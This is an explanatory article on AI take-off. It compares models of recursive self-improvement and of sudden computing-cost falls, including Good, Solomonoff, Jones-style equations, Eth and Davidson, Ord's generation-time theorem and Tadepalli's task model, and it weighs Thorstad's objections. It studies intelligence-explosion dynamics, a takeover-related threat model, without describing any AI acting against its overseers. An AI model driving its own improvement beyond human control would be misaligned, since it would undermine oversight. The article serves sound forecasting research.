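# Self-improving AI research and sudden falls in computing costs as causes of rapid AI progress, and why specialists' forecasts may leave them out

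## What take-off means and what the two drivers are

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved fast for more than a decade, and a common way to forecast its progress is to extend the past trend. Two mechanisms could make progress much faster than that trend suggests. AI systems could take over part of the research that produces better AI, so that each improvement helps produce the next. Or the cost of computing could drop suddenly, so that researchers get far more of it for their money than past prices would have led them to expect. Writers have discussed machines that design better machines since the 1960s, but they still disagree about how likely either mechanism is and how much difference it would make.

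Some forecasts include neither driver. In 2012 Murray Shanahan, who had worked for twenty years on knowledge representation (storing facts in a form a machine can reason from), estimated that the field had come a tenth of the way to human ability in that time, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the remaining nine tenths would take 180 years. The economist Robin Hanson collected this and similar estimates from other specialists in *AI Progress Estimate*. Hanson concluded that if 5–10% in two decades is typical, then at "current rates of progress" AI will probably take at least another hundred years to reach human level, and perhaps many hundreds. The result depends heavily on which specialists are asked. The same method gives 372 years from Hanson's sample and 36 from a larger 2016 survey, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI).

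Extrapolating from "current rates of progress" assumes that researchers will still be people, who take years to train and work at human speed, even if there are more of them. It also assumes that computing will keep getting cheaper at its old pace. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of AI beyond human level, puts the gain in computing per dollar at about 1.5 times a year over six decades, which compounds to more than three-thousandfold in twenty years. A forecast that extends this trend therefore already includes enormous gains in hardware, and leaves out only a break from the trend.

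### The speed of take-off and its date

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes his end point as intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". Bostrom calls a take-off fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the claim of such rapid growth is extraordinary and that its defenders have not produced the evidence for it.

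Writers disagree about when take-off starts and ends. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures it from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, so Davidson's take-off ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson thinks the more important disagreement is about this earlier period, when AI is still below human level but already has huge effects. Other writers distinguish soft from hard take-offs by the number of leaders as well as the speed. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, by Brian Tomasik, describes a soft take-off as one in which many sectors of society adjust together to incremental advances, and a hard take-off as one in which a single project races ahead.

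How fast take-off goes is a separate question from when it starts. A person may expect human-level AI in two years and little change afterwards, or expect it in fifty years and a transformed world a few months later. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra compares views of take-off that share a date. She supposes that by mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the fast view, AI that automates its own research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then takes only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop starts only once machines have also automated the physical work behind AI, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt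 the extreme risks of AI expect no take-off at all, and think automated science would only speed up research modestly or keep it from stagnating.

All of these people agree about 2028. In practice the two estimates are not quite independent. Cotra notes that someone who expects a slow take-off probably also expects a later start. The drivers can also affect both estimates. AI that does a third of the research on AI may bring human-level systems nearer long before any take-off begins, so self-improvement can affect even a forecast of a date, like the one from 2012.

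### Good's argument and recursive self-improvement

The classic argument for an explosive take-off comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers fills in the steps. If people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will be better than they are at designing machines. It can therefore design one more intelligent than any they could design, including itself. The same reasoning applies to that machine and to each one after it.

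Good's argument includes no timetable. Each machine might need ten years to produce its successor, or each successor might be only slightly better than the last. Thorstad points out that even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is why most models of an explosion require growth faster than exponential. Whether AI research can produce such growth, and for how long, depends on facts about research that Good's reasoning does not cover.

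Good's machine also needs no human help. The usual modern term, recursive self-improvement, is much broader. It means that AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, which then contributes more. The definition in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. The AI may edit its own files or help build an entirely new system, and the gains may quickly dwindle. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has been under way for years. Forethought's minor early examples include AI that found better methods for training neural networks (2016) and AI that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices (2022).

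A software intelligence explosion is a far stronger claim. It means that AI progress accelerates greatly through better software alone, while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that this does not require a sudden leap in ability from one system to the next; many small steps in quick succession would be enough.

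### Three inputs to AI progress

To see where each driver acts, it helps to split AI progress into three inputs. Companies spend money on computing. Each dollar buys a certain number of computing operations, and this is the price-performance of the hardware. Each operation then yields more or less AI work, depending on the quality of the algorithms and the training data; that is software efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending grows about 2.5 times a year, price-performance 1.5 times and software efficiency 3 times. The three multiply:

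2.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 11.25

Each year the industry spends 2.5 times as much on computing and gets 1.5 times as many operations per dollar, so it gets 3.75 times as much computing as the year before. Software improvements cut the operations needed for the same result to a third, so what researchers call effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold, which would compound to a ten-billion-fold increase over a decade. Effective compute is an input, though, and ten times as much of it need not mean ten times the ability. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability grows in proportion to it or far more slowly.

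The hardware figures are fairly solid. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of training leading systems grows 3.5-fold a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training computation that Epoch AI has measured since 2020. The chip gains have been uneven, with performance per dollar nearly flat until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubling as Nvidia's new Blackwell chips took over most of the spending. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a lower figure of about 1.3-fold a year, from an analysis of what it costs to reach a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

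Software efficiency, the factor that self-improvement mainly affects, is the one researchers know least about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which divides progress differently, into computing, algorithms and data, gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year for algorithms. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess for software as a whole is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Replacing the 3 in the multiplication with 2 or 50 gives a total of 7.5 or 187.5.

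Ho also gives a reason to distrust the multiplication, which treats the inputs as independent. In one set of experiments, researchers compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed about 6 times less computation for the same result at a small scale, and 26 times less at thirty times that scale. Some of what looks like better software may therefore be a result of using more computing. If so, cheaper computing would also raise software efficiency, and progress would be harder for AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips than the multiplication suggests.

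### Where the two drivers act

Self-improvement mainly increases software efficiency. AI systems can devise and test better training methods on existing chips, and developers can use the improved system in the next round of research almost immediately. Better chips take longer because they have to be manufactured. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on software partly for this reason, though they accept that AI could contribute to hardware too.

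A sudden fall in computing costs raises price-performance. Suppose, for illustration, that operations per dollar rose tenfold in one year instead of by half. The product for that year would be 75 instead of 11.25, and hardware would have made nearly six years of ordinary progress. Automated researchers could produce the same 75 by raising software efficiency 20-fold instead of threefold. After a single fall in costs, price-performance may go back to growing 1.5 times a year from its new level, though developers would have far more computing power to run their existing systems. Better software, by contrast, gives better automated researchers, who may raise the software factor again the following year.

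In 2010, Chalmers drew a related distinction between the intelligence explosion and a possible "speed explosion", in which human-level AI designs faster processors, runs faster on them and so finishes the next design sooner. Either could happen without the other. In the speed explosion, however, AI causes the hardware gains, whereas a new manufacturing process could cut the cost of computing without any contribution from AI.

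Neither driver acts directly on spending, which has also produced surprises. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This growth makes the old forecasts harder to judge. Chan and colleagues report that AI now writes most of the code at AI companies, and the forecast of 180 years looks far too long. But a forecaster in 2012 could have been right to expect no sudden fall in costs and little self-improvement for a decade, and still have been badly wrong because they didn't foresee how much spending would grow.

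### Narrow-system experts

A narrow-system expert is a researcher whose knowledge comes from building AI for particular tasks or subfields, such as robotic grasping or speech recognition, rather than from studying AI progress as a whole. Someone who has worked on grasping for twenty years probably knows better than any general forecaster which problems remain and why they are hard. But they may not have learned much from that work about the price of chips, or about how much research AI has taken over in other laboratories.

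Many people who build particular systems do think about both drivers. Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Barto, who developed basic methods of neural networks and reinforcement learning, co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Thore Graepel, who helped build the Go-playing program AlphaGo, co-wrote both that paper and the one by Genewein and colleagues, which includes cheaper computing and recursive improvement in its account of future progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, though academics were more sceptical of it than staff of the leading companies.

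A forecaster may also leave something out deliberately and with good reason. Both drivers may be too slow or too remote to affect a prediction about next year's warehouse robots. But a 180-year forecast that leaves them out in effect assumes that neither will operate in that time, or that neither would change much if it did. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much the results of AI research can speed up further research, how likely a large fall in computing costs is, and whether more research or computing would speed up the task in question.

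## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

### Doublings that get shorter

The simplest model of research that speeds itself up is about hardware. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI then takes over their work. After one doubling, the AI researchers run on machines twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. Together the doublings take

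2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and at the end of the fourth year computing speed is infinite, at least on paper. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the model in this form in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and traces it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

The original is less abrupt. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that people keep buying artificial researchers who work alongside the human ones. Two equations describe the loop:

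dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733·c

Here c is the size of the research community, which starts at 1, R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Each dollar spent adds more researchers as computing gets cheaper, and more researchers make the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff chose 0.1733 so that x would double every four years if the community stayed at its original size.

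For any spending above zero, c reaches infinity on a definite date. If a year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, that date is about 4.6 years away. With a tenth of that spending it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth about 21.5, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop working near that point, though he thought the research community would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

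The model leaves out the increasing resources that progress requires. In its second equation, a community of fixed size halves the cost of computing every four years forever, whereas chipmakers have needed more and more people and money to keep up their pace. The model also leaves out the time it takes to build a chip factory and the physical limits on chip performance. Solomonoff himself pointed out that past gains had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and wrote that the expectation of further ones rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past".

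In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) modeled a similar feedback loop by assuming that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as it did under Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years). If computers add the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed grows as 1/(1 − t) and becomes infinite at time t = 1. This model also doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

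### Jones's equation and the meaning of r

Economists who study growth had already worked out how to include that difficulty. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, takes as its starting point an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Written for AI research, it is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing yields, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The argument depends mainly on the two exponents, λ and β.

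The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.8, they make progress only about 1.74 times as fast (2^0.8), because they duplicate some of each other's work and spend time on coordination. Models of this kind usually assume that λ is at most 1. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff argued that the parts of one large machine can share everything they know, so a machine twice as large should do more than twice as much science, which would put λ above 1.

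The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth of efficiency:

growth rate = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve, and if β is 0.5, each doubling lowers it by 29%. Progress would therefore slow steadily with a human workforce of constant size. This hasn't happened in AI research so far because the workforce and its computing have kept growing.

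Full automation changes where the labour comes from. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power available to run them multiplied by their efficiency, or L = C·A. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting C·A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

A doubling of efficiency now affects the growth rate in two ways. The larger workforce multiplies the rate by 2^λ, and the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Computing power C raises the growth rate but does not appear in the condition, so a sudden fall in the cost of computing would make research faster but would not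 affect whether it then accelerates.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. If β is 1, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. If β is 0.5, r is 1.6, and each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Months needed if r = 0.8 | Months needed if r = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
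| 2nd | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| 3rd | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| 4th | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| 10th | 20.9 | 0.9 |

The times in the last column shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, as in the simplified version of Solomonoff's model. Here that period is about 32 months. Efficiency also grows without limit in the middle column, but more and more slowly.

Here r always means λ/β, but Ord uses it for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls γ. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. In the accelerating example, λ/β is 1.6 and the exponent is 1.3. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses this ratio to measure r from data, with effort as an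 average over researchers and two kinds of computing, weighted by what each costs.

Any exponent above 1 produces an infinite value at a finite time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved a simple version in which an exponent of 2 gives an infinite value at time 1 and an exponent of 1.1 gives one at time 10. Moravec also found an intermediate case, in which x improves at the rate x·(1 + log x). Here x outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date.

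### Eth and Davidson's toy model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the same contest with whole numbers in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed set of computers runs one artificial researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. In this model, better software only reduces the computing power each researcher needs and doesn't make the researchers any cleverer.

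If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months to write the 6, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18. The work gets harder faster than the workforce grows, so progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling instead takes only 3 papers, and each later one takes 50% more than the one before, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the number of researchers becomes infinite at eight months. The outcome depends on whether each doubling needs more or less than twice as many papers as the last. Tripling the papers each time corresponds to an r of 0.63, and increasing them by 50% corresponds to an r of 1.71.

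Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Once automation is complete, a company can use the chips that trained its system to run copies of it. Eth and Davidson expect the equivalent of millions of excellent researchers soon afterwards, and they roughly guess that this alone would cut the time AI software takes to double in efficiency from six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency then grows about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which is roughly how fast they think the best AI systems were improving in 2025 with the help of more and better chips. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series would finish in under three months.

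Steady exponential growth lies between the two cases, but it needs an r of exactly 1 and so seems unlikely to happen by chance. Eth and Davidson suggest that people could hold progress near that line anyway, by restricting research when it seems too fast and relaxing the rules when it seems too slow, much as governments did with Covid restrictions. They also expect r to fall in the long run, because any given set of chips must have some best possible software that further research could not improve. The possible size of a software intelligence explosion depends on how far the first fully automated systems are from that limit. Eth and Davidson think the distance is probably large, partly because those systems will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up.

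### Improvement comes in steps

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain were used as soon as someone found it. In practice, a company designs a system, trains it, and only then uses it for the next round of research. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, and the volume rises in steps of that length. People can't hear steps that short, so a smooth equation describes the howl well, but the steps in AI research may last months.

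The time for one trip round the loop is the generation time. Call the length of the nth trip Tₙ and the gain in AI's ability from it ΔAₙ. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two things are true:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … adds up to infinity

The proof covers three cases. If the trips take infinitely long in total, only a limited number can finish before any given date, and since each gain is finite, the total gain by that date is finite too. If the gains add up to a finite total, ability stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many trips. If the trips take a finite time in total and their gains add up to infinity, ability passes every level within that time.

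Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a short walk into infinitely many steps. Trips that keep getting shorter don't always meet it. If they last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length is infinite, so ability never reaches infinity, however large the gain from each trip. If they instead last 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they all finish within two years, and ability reaches infinity even if each trip adds only one unit.

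Suppose that λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so that r is 2, and that AI doubles its efficiency in the first three months. In the continuous equation, efficiency reaches infinity after about ten months. If each cycle of improvement instead takes a fixed three months, efficiency is only 76 times its starting level after a year and about five billion times after two years. It never becomes infinite, but it grows so fast that physical limits would have to stop the growth long before the end of the second year.

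This example also shows why doubling times are a poor guide. In the last of the eight cycles, efficiency doubles about every eight days, although the cycle still takes three months. A forecaster who watched only the doubling time would see it fall towards zero and might expect infinite growth at a definite date. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for long training runs.

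The correction affects the older models unevenly. In the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, the generation time halves at each step, so the model still reaches infinity under the theorem. But this halving then looks much harder to believe, since engineers would soon have to bring out a new generation of chips every day and then every second. Eth and Davidson's toy model reaches infinity at eight months because its computers start running the better software as soon as the papers exist, without a training run in between.

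Eth and Davidson thought training time would delay an explosion rather than prevent one, because developers can use part of each gain to shorten the next training run. If software became 30 times as efficient, they could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger system. Eth and Davidson argue that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, the length of a run could eventually approach zero. By Ord's theorem, the total time must also be finite, so making each run somewhat shorter is not enough. Ord doubts that the time can get anywhere near zero. AI may rewrite the software around a model (the tools and instructions it works with) in seconds, but those gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same. A better method for the main training run takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades.

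Ord therefore expects an explosion, if one comes, to go through phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. The growth rate rises only in the next phase, as AI takes over and the generation time shrinks. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth may settle into a much faster exponential, and it levels off when the room for improvement runs out. How much the acceleration matters depends on that minimum. If each generation brings a doubling, a minimum of three months gives a sixteenfold gain each year, and a minimum of one month gives a gain of about 4,000-fold.

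### Efficiency, capability and the tasks left to people

Jones's equation also treats researchers as interchangeable when adding them up. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The assumption also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system would be as good as a strong one.

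Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them per unit of computing. People do the remaining tasks. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the others. For example, a laboratory with unlimited code will make little progress if nobody can judge which experiments are worth running.

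If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold back the rest. Suppose that AI does its share instantly and for free, and that all the human researchers move to what remains. Research output then has a ceiling of

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ (sigma) measures how far more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, it cannot make up for it at all. An AI that can do 90% of the tasks then raises output tenfold at most, and one that can do 99% raises it a hundredfold. At the model's central value of 0.61, the ceilings are about 370-fold and 130,000-fold. The ceiling can thus be very high, but more efficient AI does nothing to raise it. Only automating more tasks does.

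If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, computing becomes the limit, because the same amount of it has to be spread over more tasks. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough computing to do the work of another 1,000. Its output can't exceed that of 2,000 people, however many tasks the AI learns. In this model, efficiency gains raise the limit by letting the same computers do more work, much as population growth enlarges a human workforce.

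An explosion therefore needs two kinds of returns above 1. Tadepalli assumes that efficiency grows as A^η and that the human share of tasks shrinks as A^(−μ), where A now stands for the general level of AI technology. The conditions are

efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns are the r of the earlier models, and equal λ/β when η is 1. The capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Long-run growth depends on the smaller of the two, however large the other is.

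Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of tasks that AI can complete. The evaluation organisation METR measures this as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different assumptions, and efficiency returns were the smaller of the two in 80%. On these figures, an explosion is more likely to be prevented because AI labour doesn't get cheaper fast enough than because of the hardest tasks, which are commonly expected to be the obstacle.

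The 49% is a share of simulations, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The finding about capability also depends on the assumption that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. If a few short tasks stay out of reach, such as judging which of two research directions is more promising, the human share eventually stops shrinking and the ceiling stops rising. The model never reaches full automation, and it treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as merely more efficient. It also leaves out the computing that experiments use, which may be one of the largest obstacles. Ord's correction applies here too, because the model assumes that every gain takes effect at once. Where it produces infinite growth at a finite date, adding a fixed generation time would leave only very fast growth.

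### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence rests on four more specific objections, which can be tested with the models. One is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond where the easy fish are caught first, and AI would be fishing in the same pond as people. For example, US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He argues that even a small loss of productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

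That is true, but gains in the workforce also compound. Thorstad's main example from computing is Moore's law. Chip researchers' productivity fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, so keeping up the same pace took about eighteen times as much effort by the end. With a doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over that period. Had all that improvement gone into running artificial chip researchers, their number would have grown three-million-fold while the work became eighteen times as hard. In Jones's equation, without crowding, this gives an r of about 5, far above 1. Falling productivity alone therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. The example doesn't show that one was possible in chips, though, since chipmakers also needed factories and capital, and software may have a lower r.

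Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine tenths of an algorithm's steps become instant and the last tenth stays as slow, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. This is the same tenfold ceiling as in Tadepalli's model when σ is 0. Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck is enough to slow self-improvement. In the task-based model, this is true of any task that is never automated. But research can still accelerate if the bottleneck keeps shrinking fast enough. Generation time is also a bottleneck, and Ord's theorem shows that it prevents infinite growth unless it disappears entirely. The objection is therefore strong against unlimited growth but much weaker against a tenfold or hundredfold acceleration.

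Physical limits make a similar difference. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. He also recalls a famous model from 1960 in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. The model fitted population growth at the time, but growth later slowed, and the United Nations expected a plateau of about 11 billion by 2100. Most people who model an intelligence explosion would agree that AI progress must also level off, but they disagree with Thorstad about how high the plateau is. Limits on transistors are also weak evidence about how much the software on existing chips could improve, though Thorstad suspects that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible.

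The remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

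This depends partly on the scale used to measure progress. The Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithms of a player's strength. A program that gains the same number of points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, so its progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds. Ord concludes that it is unclear which description of chess is right. The models based on Jones's equation avoid the problem by counting how much research AI can do on a given set of chips instead of how intelligent it is. But, as Ord accepts, the explosion in these models is in the supply of labour. A million times as much work from researchers of human ability would be an enormous change, but it isn't the machine in Good's argument that far surpasses every human mind. To build that machine, the AI researchers would have to find ways of making AI more intelligent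 as well as cheaper, and the equations do not show that they could.

Thorstad also examines the two best-known philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers relies on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he argues that Alan Turing was only modestly more intelligent than an average person, yet could design a computer when the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained to be made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

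Bostrom models the rate of progress as the amount of skilled design effort divided by the difficulty of further progress, which he calls recalcitrance. He gives reasons why recalcitrance might stay low, such as that an AI could read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such steps might bring quick gains at first, but sees no reason why the gains should continue until machines far surpass humans.

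Ord shows mathematically that measurements over a limited period can neither establish nor rule out that growth is heading for infinity, unless one assumes a particular equation, because the answer depends on the whole of the later path. A few years of slow progress are therefore not enough for a sceptic to conclude that it isn't.

Thorstad argues against the prediction of a long period of accelerating growth that ends with machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Much smaller effects would still make a forecast wrong if it assumes the old rate of progress. Eth and Davidson's case with an r of 0.7 fizzles out, but only after a thirtyfold gain within a year. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. At that speed, the 180 years that Shanahan's estimate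 implied in 2012 would shrink to 18.

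## How a sudden fall in the cost of computing would act

Jones's equation for automated research contains a term for computing power, C, which stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion. A sudden fall in the price of computing would let developers raise C without spending more. The fall would also help in ways that are not in the equation, even while people still do most of the research.

### What developers could do with more computing

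The most direct use of cheaper computing is to train larger systems. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which was essentially GPT-2 with far more computing power. GPT-3 could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent. The time saved depends on how fast the other inputs are growing. A tenfold fall in price is equivalent to nearly six years of ordinary hardware progress, but if spending keeps growing and software keeps improving at recent rates, it would bring the next systems forward by a little under a year.

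Developers could also run more experiments. When computing is scarce, researchers have to guess which few ideas are worth testing, but with more of it they can test many at once. This helps human researchers as well as AI ones.

The remaining use is to run more AI researchers, or faster ones. Forethought estimates that the chips needed to train a leading system in 2025 could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. But the first systems able to do an expert's research may be much more expensive to run. If a copy needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. A tenfold fall in the price of computing would let the same budget do the work of tens of thousands.

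Faster chips, by contrast, would speed up an AI even if nobody improved its software. Bostrom (1998) pointed out in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that a human-level AI would think twice as fast on processors of twice the speed. After a few more doublings, it would still have roughly human abilities but would think far faster than a person.

### A tenfold increase in the equation

When AI does all the research, software efficiency grows at the rate

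growth rate = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

Suppose that λ, the exponent for crowding, is 0.5, and that C rises tenfold overnight and stays there. Since 10^0.5 is about 3.2, software efficiency starts to grow about 3.2 times as fast. The growth rate is higher by the same factor at every later value of A, so the remaining time to any given level of software efficiency falls by that factor too, whether r is above or below 1.

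The table assumes that the next doubling would have taken six months without the extra computing.

| Months needed | r = 0.8, old C | r = 0.8, tenfold C | r = 1.6, old C | r = 1.6, tenfold C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6.0 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| 10th doubling | 13.1 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| All ten doublings | 91 | 29 | 36 | 11 |

With an r of 0.8, each doubling takes 9% longer than the one before, with or without the extra computing. With it, growth starts faster but still slows. The fourteenth doubling takes almost six months, so growth is back to its old pace about four years after the price fall. By then efficiency has risen about 16,000-fold, compared with about 90-fold without the extra computing. With an r of 1.6, each doubling takes 12% less time than the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after 16 months on the new computers, compared with 49 on the old ones.

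A single price fall can therefore hasten a take-off, and it can trigger one if it allows the training run that first produces automated researchers. But it can't sustain a take-off, and if r is below 1, growth will slow again, though there may be a great deal of progress first.

The factor of 3.2 depends on λ. It is 6.3 if λ is 0.8, and 10 if there is no crowding. Chips that are cheaper but no faster only add more AI researchers, and Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, doubts that 10,000 people could do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten. If each chip instead became ten times as fast, the same number of AI researchers would work ten times as fast without extra crowding. If their experiments sped up too, the wait would be a tenth as long whatever the value of λ.

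### From a lower price to more computing

The calculation assumes that a tenfold fall in price gives developers ten times as much computing. Several things can prevent this, at least for a while.

Manufacturers first have to make the chips. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes what happens when human-level AI creates a surge in demand for computing. A single project can at first double its computing by doubling its spending. As more investors enter, they bid up the price of machines until running one more copy of an AI costs about as much as the copy earns. Supply catches up only when manufacturers build new factories, which normally takes several years. Limited supply could also keep prices high after the invention of a cheaper manufacturing process. If only one factory could use the process, buyers would compete for its output, and the manufacturer could keep most of the saving as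 profit.

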